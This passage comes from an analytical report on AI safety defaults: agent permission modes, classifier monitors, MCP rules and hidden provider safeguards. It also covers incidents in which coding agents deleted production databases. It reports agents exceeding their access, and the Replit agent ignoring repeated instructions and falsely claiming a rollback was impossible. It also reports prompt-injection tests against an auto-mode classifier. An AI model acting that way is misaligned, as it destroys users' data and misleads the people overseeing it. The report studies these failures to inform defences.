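Most of these tests would miss a change in a safety filter. Gao and colleagues used encyclopedia passages, coding problems and ordinary chat requests, and a filter that acts only on dangerous requests would not change the answers to any of them. *Real Money, Fake Models* did include collections of harmful requests, so an audit that covers safety filters is possible.

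Testing a filter for missed harm is riskier for an ordinary developer. She can safely check whether the filter blocks harmless requests by sending it some. But to find out which harmful requests it lets through, she has to send harmful ones, which may look like abuse to the provider. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer who keeps sending high-risk biology questions could lose access to the model. In the inspection model, this makes it harder to check for missed harm, which developers already have less reason to look for.

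## What agent frameworks allow and ask by default

A safety filter limits what a model can write. An agent can also act, so somebody has to decide what it may do. A programmer can build a basic agent in a few lines of Python, where `ask_model` stands for a call to an AI API:

```
while True:
    reply = ask_model(messages)
    messages.append(reply.text)
    if reply.command is None:
        break
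    result = subprocess.run(reply.command, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    messages.append(result.stdout + result.stderr)
```

The loop runs whatever command the model generates and adds the output to the conversation. Its programmer made five decisions, perhaps without noticing. The model has one tool, the command line, which can do almost anything. No command needs approval. Commands can reach every file and network available to the programmer's account. Everything a command prints enters the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The model gets no instructions except the programmer's.

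Developers who use an agent framework leave these five decisions to its makers, who usually choose differently.

### Open, partial, closed and tiered defaults

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Sixteen of the products let people set the agent's scope, meaning the tools, files and networks it can reach. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent is running, and 14 accept written policies. The survey relies on public documents, so it may miss protections that companies don't describe.

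Some written policies are only requests to the model. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and the code editor Cursor reads similar rules files, but both tools just add the text to the model's instructions. If the model ignores a rule, the file can't enforce it.

Wang, Li and Tian sort the products by their default behavior. A sandbox here is a boundary, often enforced by the operating system, that limits what a program can access.

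| Default | What the agent can do at first | Examples as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anything | Aider, which has no sandbox |
| Partial | Common actions, with approval for riskier ones | Cursor, which edits files freely but asks before shell commands; Claude Code |
| Closed | Little, until someone grants access | Codex; Gemini CLI; Copilot CLI, which asks people to trust each directory |
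| Tiered | Different things at different layers | OpenClaw, which denies by default for the agent but allows tools inside its sandbox; Amazon Bedrock |

These classes are rough. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, counts as closed, but it could read and edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking as of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It had no network access and needed permission to change files outside that folder.

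The entry for Claude Code went out of date within four months. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described a default that required approval for every file change and shell command. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. By late November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

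Wang, Li and Tian also wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Auto mode comes close to doing so. Fixed rules still settle some actions before they reach the classifier, but the classifier decides most of the rest in place of the user. Codex has a similar reviewer, which users have to turn on.

### One command in two products

If the engineer who typed "Kill the Python process that is stuck on the test server" were using Codex with its default settings, Codex would ask before running a command that connects to the server, because that command needs the network.

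Claude Code's auto mode first applies the engineer's own rules, which can allow a command, block it or force a prompt. With a few exceptions, read-only actions and edits inside the project folder then go ahead. Everything else, including this command, goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to prompting the engineer.

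The classifier would probably allow this command, since the engineer asked for it. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of containers on a cluster), and the classifier stopped it.

Anthropic publishes long lists of what the classifier blocks and allows by default. It blocks production deployments, disabling a security test, and downloading code and running it immediately. It allows Claude to install the packages a project declares, send a stored password to the service it belongs to, and push code to the project's main branch. A team that wants a person to approve every push can add a rule that forces a prompt. Anthropic now decides what to allow by default, but developers can still print the full lists with a single command and change them.

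Some defaults are harder to see because they depend on how a session starts. According to Anthropic, programs built with its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, now start in Manual mode, where any call that needs approval fails unless the developer has supplied a way to approve it. Before version 2.1.302, some of these programs could start in auto mode instead if they ran through another cloud provider or if the developer had turned off telemetry, which reports usage data to Anthropic. A privacy setting could therefore change which actions an agent took without asking.

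The developer's own checks can also depend on the mode. Anthropic warns that in auto mode and two others, Claude Code can approve some tool calls before running the callback a developer wrote to approve or reject them. A developer who tested the callback only in Manual mode might not notice this.

### How permissions grow

Approval prompts often include an option to always allow an action. Wang, Li and Tian found that in most products, permissions could grow during a session but not shrink. The only exceptions they found were OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator settings. Users of some other products can edit a settings file, but the researchers say people rarely narrow a permission once they have widened it.

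They inferred this from how the products work, without measuring what users did. Anthropic's published measurements show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking the user. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and that another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but even if they are only of those with rules, the two groups together make up about a quarter of active users.

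A rule that allows any command starting with `python` looks narrow. It also allows this one, which deletes a whole folder:

```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('uploads')"
```

Permissions usually only grow, but auto mode ignores rules this broad until the user switches to another mode.

Users started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The old default was strict, which drove some users to a setting with almost no protection.

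The fatigue seems to come partly from what users are asked to approve. Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Plans appear less often and describe the whole job, so they may be easier to judge. They may also be wrong more often than single commands.

### Does a person add anything?

Wang, Li and Tian argue that people have to stay involved however good models become, for two reasons. A request may leave out something only the user knows, such as which old files still matter. And an attacker who can fool the agent with text hidden in a web page may also be able to fool the model that checks the agent.

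In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases that depend on the user's private knowledge.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using another model to grade the harm. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each.

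To make the classifier harder to fool, Claude Code doesn't send it the results of tool calls, so the text of a malicious web page doesn't reach it directly. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 720 attacks of this kind on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a more demanding test. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

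### What reaches the model

In the handwritten loop, everything a command prints goes into the model's context, and most agent frameworks do the same. Programmers often print a value while testing to check that it is right. This is usually harmless on their own screen, even if the value is a password, but printing it in an agent loop puts it in the model's context.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied credential leaks in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a task. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, about a tenth of those in an online marketplace. After searching the skills for suspicious code and text, they ran 3,156 of them in Claude Code with fake credentials. Three researchers then reviewed the skills that seemed to leak and found 437 with accidental leaks and another 83 that were malicious.

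In 352 of the 437 (80.5%), printed output or similar messages exposed information. One skill for Google's office software printed the tokens that give access to a user's account. The framework passed them to the model, so anyone who could get the agent to repeat its output could obtain them.

A token can be in the model's context without having been stolen. Of the 437 skills, 237 leaked at most once in three ordinary runs, but did leak when the researchers hid a malicious instruction in something the skill read. The study also counts skills, not users, and many of these skills may have very few users.

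The problem is hidden from the programmer because a `print` statement still looks as if it writes to a screen, much as `post.user` in Rails looks as if it reads from memory. A framework could protect users of every skill at once by masking anything that resembles a credential before passing the output on.

Frameworks also drop text. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code compacts it, replacing older messages with a shorter version. Virtual memory moves data out when space runs short, but later restores it unchanged. If a user says "don't push" early in a long session, the classifier enforces this by rereading the conversation before each action, so the limit can disappear if compaction removes the message. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for any limit that must hold.

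Frameworks can add instructions too. Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic documents this, but someone who turned on auto mode only to avoid permission prompts might not expect the agent to also ask fewer questions about the task, which are one way for it to learn what the user left out. Other additions protect the user. For example, if a scan finds signs of an attack in a web page, Claude Code adds a warning before Claude reads the page.

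### A default inside a tool

The tools an agent calls have their own defaults. On 29 November 2026, an agent at the web company Wbcom Designs was replacing the featured images on posts on one of the company's own sites. According to *AI Agents on Client Sites* (Dubey, 2026), the agent ran a publishing tool with its default settings, which deleted each old image. Ten posts still used those images as banners in the text, so their banners broke.

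Dubey doesn't show the code, but a tool like this might begin as follows:

```
def set_featured_image(post_id, image_id, delete_old=True):
```

The agent then only has to write `set_featured_image(214, 981)`, which leaves `delete_old` at its default of `True`. Whoever chose that default may have been thinking of a person tidying up one post. Once an agent uses the tool on many posts, the default becomes the company's policy on deleting images, although nobody at the company chose it as a policy.

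Approval doesn't reliably catch this. Dubey points out that a person who approves a plan to "replace the featured image" also unknowingly approves the deletion, because the plan doesn't mention it. A prompt for each call would show the post and the new image, but not an argument that the agent left out. A classifier given only the user's request and the call would have the same difficulty. Wang, Li and Tian describe the same missing information, but here the person approving lacks it too.

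Dubey's company had access to its own tool's code and bore the loss itself, so under the inspection model it had good reason to check. But the tool had presumably seemed to work, and checking every optional argument of every tool takes time. Dubey now recommends that tools show a preview before changing anything and never delete by default. With `delete_old=False`, the worst likely result is unused images taking up space, which is much easier to fix than a deletion.

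### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, such as a coding agent, calls them. In specifications like this one, MUST in capitals marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can set aside for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 revision, divides the protections like this:

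| Protection | Who provides it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| A person can deny tool calls | Application | SHOULD |
| The user gets confirmation prompts | Application | SHOULD |
| The user sees a tool's inputs before the call | Client | SHOULD |
| Something checks results before the model reads them | Client | SHOULD |
| A log records tool use | Client | SHOULD |
| Labels describing a tool count as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
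| Input checks, access controls, limits on the rate of calls, and cleaning of outputs | Server | MUST |

Everything in the table that keeps a person involved is a recommendation. The protocol doesn't require a particular way for users to interact with tools, so a client that never asks for approval can still comply. Model Context Protocol (2025), the previous revision, also used SHOULD for human oversight. A copy of the March 2025 revision on Glama (2025) states that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, which normally carries no formal force.

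There is a reasonable case for the weaker wording. If approval were mandatory, nobody could run an agent overnight without breaking the standard. A client could also meet the requirement with prompts that users nearly always approve. The MUST rules for servers are weak in a different way, because users usually can't see whether a server follows them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, noted that people had already reported critical vulnerabilities and data leaks in systems that use the protocol.

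MCP's labels for tools have cautious defaults. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool without labels counts as one that can change things and may destroy data. Codex always asks before calling a tool labeled as destructive. But each label applies to every call to a tool. The image tool can delete images, so an accurate label would mark it as destructive, and Codex would also ask before every harmless replacement. Splitting it into one tool that replaces images and another that deletes them would fix this, and the deletion would appear as a separate call.

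### What developers report

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, looked at what developers find difficult. They collected 8,710 online discussions from 1,575 agent projects and sorted the problems into four areas:

- **Logic:** problems with stopping a task, such as agents stuck in endless loops, made up 25.6%.
- **Performance:** problems such as lost conversation history made up 25%.
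- **Versions:** conflicts between software versions affected more than 23% of projects.
- **Tools:** problems such as permission errors and limits on outside services made up 14%.

None of the four areas is safety, and permission errors appear as obstacles to getting a tool to work. This fits the inspection model's prediction that developers notice failures that interrupt them more than risks to other people. The support is weak because the researchers were looking for difficulties in development, and someone who never notices an unsafe default won't start a discussion about it.

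They also found that combining several frameworks had become the dominant approach. A developer who does this may have to learn several sets of defaults, and a check in one framework may not cover a tool that another calls.

### The case for frameworks

Framework defaults should be compared with what a team would build for itself. The handwritten loop at the start has no sandbox, approval screen or log. A careful programmer could add an approval prompt before each command in two or three lines of code, but that would recreate the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured.

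A sandbox is much harder to build. Codex uses different operating-system features to enforce its limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. It also makes a project's version-history folder read-only and recommends read-only access to projects without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo. Before the agent starts work, OpenAI's cloud version removes the secrets needed to set up the project. According to Wang, Li and Tian, Anthropic reported that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox can ease the tradeoff between autonomy and oversight because it limits the damage from a mistake even if no one notices it.

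Framework makers can also add protections that few teams would think of. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and tells the classifier whether it found any. Framework makers may also be able to pay for testing that few small companies could afford, such as hiring a thousand testers to find out whether an approval screen works.

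These protections depend on where the agent runs. Codex's Linux sandbox may fail inside a container that blocks features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises developers to use the container to isolate the agent and start Codex with the `danger-full-access` setting. A developer who copies that setting to an ordinary laptop gives the agent roughly the same freedom as the handwritten loop.

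## Cases in which a hidden AI safety decision came to light

Between July 2025 and June 2026, four incidents drew public attention to safety decisions that the people affected hadn't known about. In two, Anthropic and OpenAI had each built a safeguard that changed some answers without telling the user. In the other two, on the coding platform Replit and at the software company PocketOS, an AI agent deleted a live database, and a protection the owner might have expected was missing.

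### Weakened answers from Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it published a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. If a request triggered the cybersecurity or biology filters, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it and the user would see a notice. Fable would still answer, but less well, if the request involved "frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train the largest language models. Anthropic wrote of the limits on these requests, "These safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

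Anthropic named three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, so a slightly different model answers. With all three, the user still sees an answer from Fable 5.

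The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each sent an average number of requests, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weaker answers. They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share, but a few teams would still have regularly received weaker answers.

The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still gives the company's reason for restricting this work. Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development as a whole and helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards." It admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but an unenforced ban would mostly help the people most willing to ignore it.

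Anthropic explained the secrecy only after people complained. In a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can cover fewer requests. Anthropic could therefore release the model quickly and interfere with very few harmless requests. This is a real tradeoff, because a narrow hidden filter could block less legitimate research than a broad visible one.

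Readers found the passage within hours of the release, and many were furious. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety is an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way.

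Some of these critics objected to the restriction and others mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help competitors build frontier models, but called the concealment a serious mistake. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why Anthropic couldn't use a classifier here, as it did for biology, and wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field.

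Lambert's complaint about trust also applies to people whose requests Anthropic never meant to affect. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training a small model can't tell whether the question was badly worded, the model wasn't good enough or the safeguard was triggered. Knowing that the policy exists gives her a reason to doubt good answers too, whereas a visible refusal affects only the request it blocks.

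The charge that Anthropic was protecting its business is harder to settle. One heading in the system card supports it somewhat by calling the measures "competitive use safeguards". But the same measure can serve both safety and business purposes, and the name doesn't show which mattered more.

Anthropic backed down within two days. On 10 June a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," apologized, and warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. In its apps, flagged requests about frontier development now went visibly to an Opus model, as flagged biology requests did, and the API returned a reason for the refusal.

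The restriction itself stayed, with almost the same justification. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert praised the company's speed but said the change did not fully repair trust.

By September, frontier development had one of the lowest false-alarm rates of any category, so a visible safeguard didn't have to stay imprecise for long.

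Outsiders could object only because Anthropic had described the policy. They would have struggled to discover it by testing, because nobody outside Anthropic had a trusted copy of Fable to compare the answers with.

### Rerouted messages in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced its safeguard in advance. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, described a router, a program that chooses which model answers each message. The router would soon send "some sensitive conversations", such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and were harder to manipulate.

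On 27 September, a user reported on X that ChatGPT was sending messages to a model called `gpt-5-chat-safety`, which OpenAI hadn't documented. The name appeared in technical data that accompanied the replies. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges the next day and found that the router had reacted to harmless messages. In one pair, both messages asked for a summary of the last reply. The plain request went to the usual model, while the one that began by calling the reply amazing and addressed the model by a pet name went to the safety model.

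The analysis shows that some harmless messages were rerouted, but not how many. All the exchanges came from one set of tests. Lex published the analysis independently and used another language model to process the data.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

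The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description was much broader than "acute distress", though OpenAI had originally offered distress as an example, not a limit. The larger problem was that readers of the September announcement still couldn't tell when the router had acted. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users also couldn't switch it off. One of them complained that the model menu had become "basically UI theater".

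OpenAI had some evidence that rerouting helped. In its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence. An October version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, the model many of the complaining users preferred. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, a distressed person whose message was rerouted from GPT-4o to this version of GPT-5 would probably have received a better answer.

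False alarms are hard to avoid because such messages are so rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages (both figures are invented). Out of 100,000 messages:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With signs of suicidal thoughts | 50 | 45 |
| Without them | 99,950 | About 1,000 |

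About 96% of the flagged messages would be harmless, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Lex's examples could therefore come from a sensitive detector, a deliberately broad policy or both.

OpenAI could have done all of this without hiding the switch, although a notice has a drawback too. Lex objected that by citing acute distress as its reason, OpenAI implicitly labelled every rerouted user as a possible crisis case. A user who saw a notice under a cheerful message could feel labelled in the same way, but would at least know why the tone had changed and could report a mistake.

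By mid-October, OpenAI had added a note, "Used GPT-5", that could appear under a reply. A participant in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (Diana, 2025) quoted OpenAI's help page. There, OpenAI called the note "the source of truth" and warned that the model's own statements about its identity could be wrong. Turley had originally advised users to ask the model itself, and OpenAI had repeated this advice on 3 October in its *Model Release Notes*, so users who followed it may have got a false answer.

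The note was also easy to miss. One user in the thread reported that it was behind a small icon on a computer and did not appear in the phone app. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on the same forum, describes a visible label but adds that the menu still showed GPT-4o as the selected model.

On 3 October OpenAI also began sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant if the conversation had started on a non-reasoning model. The company had updated this faster model to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

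A careful reader could learn that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a safeguard, but not when it acted. ChatGPT's router put another model's name in the data, which let users discover it without OpenAI's help. Anthropic's original design would have left no such clue, because every answer would have carried the same model name.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted the production database, which holds live data. *Production Guardrails for AI*, published by Galileo, a company that sells controls for AI systems, describes the incident. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. The agent also generated 4,000 fake user records. When Lemkin asked about recovery, it replied that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible.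 Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

The important decision was to let Replit's agent change live data while it was still developing the application. Lemkin's instructions, like the rules in a CLAUDE.md file, couldn't block a deletion. Many of Replit's customers choose it because they don't program, so they have little reason to know this.

The false answer about the rollback could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because Lemkin would have abandoned data that Replit could still restore if he had believed it. The reliable answer came from the system around the model, as with the question of which model is active in ChatGPT.

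Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The separation protects customers who never think about it, even if the agent ignores every instruction.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which was on servers run by the hosting company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the date as 24 April 2026.

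The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. A single request then deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were lost too.

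The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars and found that their bookings no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane and Railway agree that the token belonged to PocketOS but describe its location slightly differently. Crane says it was in a file unrelated to the task. Abdelwahab says in Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that it was stored on the customer's machine. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticizes Crane for keeping the token in the program's code, which would be worse practice, but neither Crane nor Railway says it was there.

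Crane and Abdelwahab mainly disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited token. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane didn't know it could also delete storage, and claims that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account.

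Both accounts can be true. A workspace or project token limits where a program can act, but Crane also wanted to limit which actions it could take there. A domain token restricted to the PocketOS project might still have been able to delete that project's storage. A token restricted to the staging environment would have been safer, but it might not have worked for the company's live domains.

Railway already protected against this kind of accident on its dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. When a customer deleted a volume there, the company waited 48 hours before erasing anything, but it erased a volume at once if the request came through the API. A reply in a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that the dashboard delay had existed for some time and that the agent's request bypassed it.

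Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out requests immediately. That was reasonable when a programmer had written and tested each script. But it put the safeguard in the interface that people click on, and the agent used the API beneath it. Agents that write their own SQL bypass an application's rules in the same way.

Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and by 27 April it had apparently recovered all the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway made the API wait 48 hours as well, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make the choice of token clearer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

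### Model error, permissions or carelessness?

People who discussed the two deletions mostly blamed the model, the access it had, or the person in charge. In the PocketOS case, good evidence supports each explanation.

The model made a serious mistake. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and Crane's project rules and Cursor's own instructions warned against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without any record of what produced it. The model's deletion request, which both Crane and Railway published, is much better evidence of what happened.

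This behaviour persists in newer models. In the Fable system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions, still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions" while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic also found signs inside the model that it represented these actions as transgressions while it took them. So the mistakes aren't always due to ignorance, and better knowledge alone may not prevent them.

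The case that PocketOS was careless is also fairly strong. It had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The deletion was a shell command, and Cursor's default at the time was to ask before running those. Crane doesn't say whether a prompt appeared. If someone approved the command, the safeguard failed, and if someone had turned the prompts off, PocketOS had given that safeguard up. If Cursor ran the command without asking even though prompts were on, Cursor was partly responsible for the missing protection.

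A simple way to compare the explanations is to change one thing at a time and ask what would have happened:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The model asks before deleting | Crane refuses |
| The token works only for domains | Railway rejects the request |
| The agent can't read the token | The agent can't send this request |
| The API waits 48 hours | Crane cancels the deletion |
| PocketOS keeps a recent backup elsewhere | The company restores it within hours or days |

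Any one of these changes would have prevented most of the damage, so the evidence doesn't point to a single cause. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, which is closer to the truth than any single-cause explanation but leaves out PocketOS.

A better model makes this error less often, and a more careful company protects only itself. A 48-hour delay protects all of Railway's customers, even when the cause is a person's typing error or a stolen token. Abdelwahab and Masad both responded with changes of this kind. Their responses don't prove that the missing safeguard was the main cause, since Railway can change its API but can't retrain Claude.

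The case that the user was careless is weaker at Replit. Lemkin gave clear and repeated instructions, and the platform gave the agent enough access to break them. The deletion required both a model error and excessive access. The available account is not detailed enough to determine how much Lemkin could have restricted the agent in Replit's settings.

Some people had noticed the missing protections. According to Crane, Railway's customers had been asking for more limited tokens for years. Crane had a lot to lose but hadn't noticed. As with the open MongoDB databases, this fits the inspection model less well than the idea that people ignore unlikely risks. The inspection model better fits the customers at the rental counters, who bore some of the loss and had no way to inspect anything.

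### Concealment that works leaves no case

The four cases came to light in different ways:

| Case | Decision | Layer | What people could see beforehand | How it surfaced | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Weaken answers on frontier development | Provider's changes to the prompt or model | The policy, but not its use | Readers of the system card | Visible fallback |
| ChatGPT | Send sensitive messages to another model | Provider's router | The plan, but not each switch | A model name in technical data | A note on rerouted replies |
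| Replit | Let the agent change live data | Coding platform | Little, unless a user knew what access the agent had | Missing data | Separate databases |
| PocketOS | Erase storage at once, with a broad token | Hosting company's API | The backup warning, but no warning about the token | Missing data | A 48-hour delay |

Each case came to light through a visible sign, such as a paragraph, a name or an empty database. A provider that weakened answers without changing the model's name or publishing anything about it would leave no such sign. The two known cases would suggest about four concealed safeguards in total if outsiders eventually discover half of them, and about 200 if they discover one in a hundred. The cases don't indicate which figure is closer.

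The number of known cases is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic faced a scandal over something it had published around page 13 of its own document, but a more secretive company could have done the same and avoided the criticism. Other providers might conclude from the backlash that they shouldn't conceal safeguards, or that they shouldn't write about them.

Deletions are harder to hide from their victims, but the public hears about only some of them. Lemkin was well known in the software industry, and Crane wrote an angry post that spread widely. A company that restores its data from a good backup has much less reason to tell anyone. Nobody can calculate a rate from these two cases without knowing how many agents have access to live databases and how often they delete something.

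The complaints about ChatGPT were also one-sided, as complaints about safety filters tend to be. Users noticed when the router moved a harmless message, because the tone of the reply changed, but only OpenAI had the data to check whether the router had missed messages from people in danger.

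## Interviews, contracts and law on whose decision a default is

In the PocketOS case, Crane and Railway each thought the other should have limited what the agent's token could do. Researchers have asked practitioners who is responsible for similar decisions outside such disputes, and contracts and laws assign that responsibility formally.

### What database administrators choose

Database administrators are most likely to know which isolation level a company uses. *What Are We Doing With Our Lives?* (Pavlo, 2017) reports a survey of administrators that drew 50 responses covering 79 databases. Forty-eight of the databases ran most or all of their transactions at Read Committed, a level that can let two simultaneous withdrawals overdraw an account. At most seven ran most or all of them at Serializable. Administrators said that Serializable wasn't worth the overhead, or that they had always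 used the level they were using. Fifty responses can't represent the whole industry, but the gap between the two levels is very wide.

Pavlo was addressing database researchers, whose recent papers mostly assumed that applications used Serializable. Pavlo had written such papers too, and called the resulting research "essentially irrelevant". But Pavlo admitted that researchers didn't understand how weaker isolation levels affected applications. Read Committed might be good enough, or "maybe people don't know how dirty their data actually is". So when an administrator says that Serializable isn't worth the overhead, she can measure the overhead, but nobody has measured the benefit.

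Other people may not have compared anything. In PostgreSQL's *Do you use SERIALIZABLE transaction mode?* (2011), a poll on the project's website, 83 of 190 people, some of them probably joking, chose the answer "What's SERIALIZABLE?" Only 29 said they depended on it in production, and even they weren't getting full serializability, which PostgreSQL didn't offer until version 9.1 came out later that year. Bailis reported in *Understanding Weak Isolation Is a Serious Problem* that he had found no database architect, researcher or user who could explain when weak isolation was good enough.

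Cheng and colleagues collected 93 bugs that partly answer Pavlo's question. One shop owner with about 100 orders a day put the chance of an error at 2% to 5%. Another person reported a customer with "thousands of duplicated and even quadruplicated products". These reports show that weak isolation can do real damage, but not how many of Pavlo's 79 databases it affected.

Almost nobody in those discussions proposed apologizing to customers and correcting the data by hand. Cheng and colleagues also suggest a reason, which is that the shop owner and the developer belong to different organizations. A company that wrote its own software might treat an oversold item as a cost of doing business, but a shop owner who uses someone else's software sees it as a bug for the developer to fix.

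### Somebody else's module

AI developers also tend to leave such problems to someone else. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The companies ranged from small start-ups to firms with more than 100,000 workers, and the interviewees lived on four continents. All but one were men. Most accepted that AI could cause harm, but thought that preventing it was another person's job. Three of them show the pattern:

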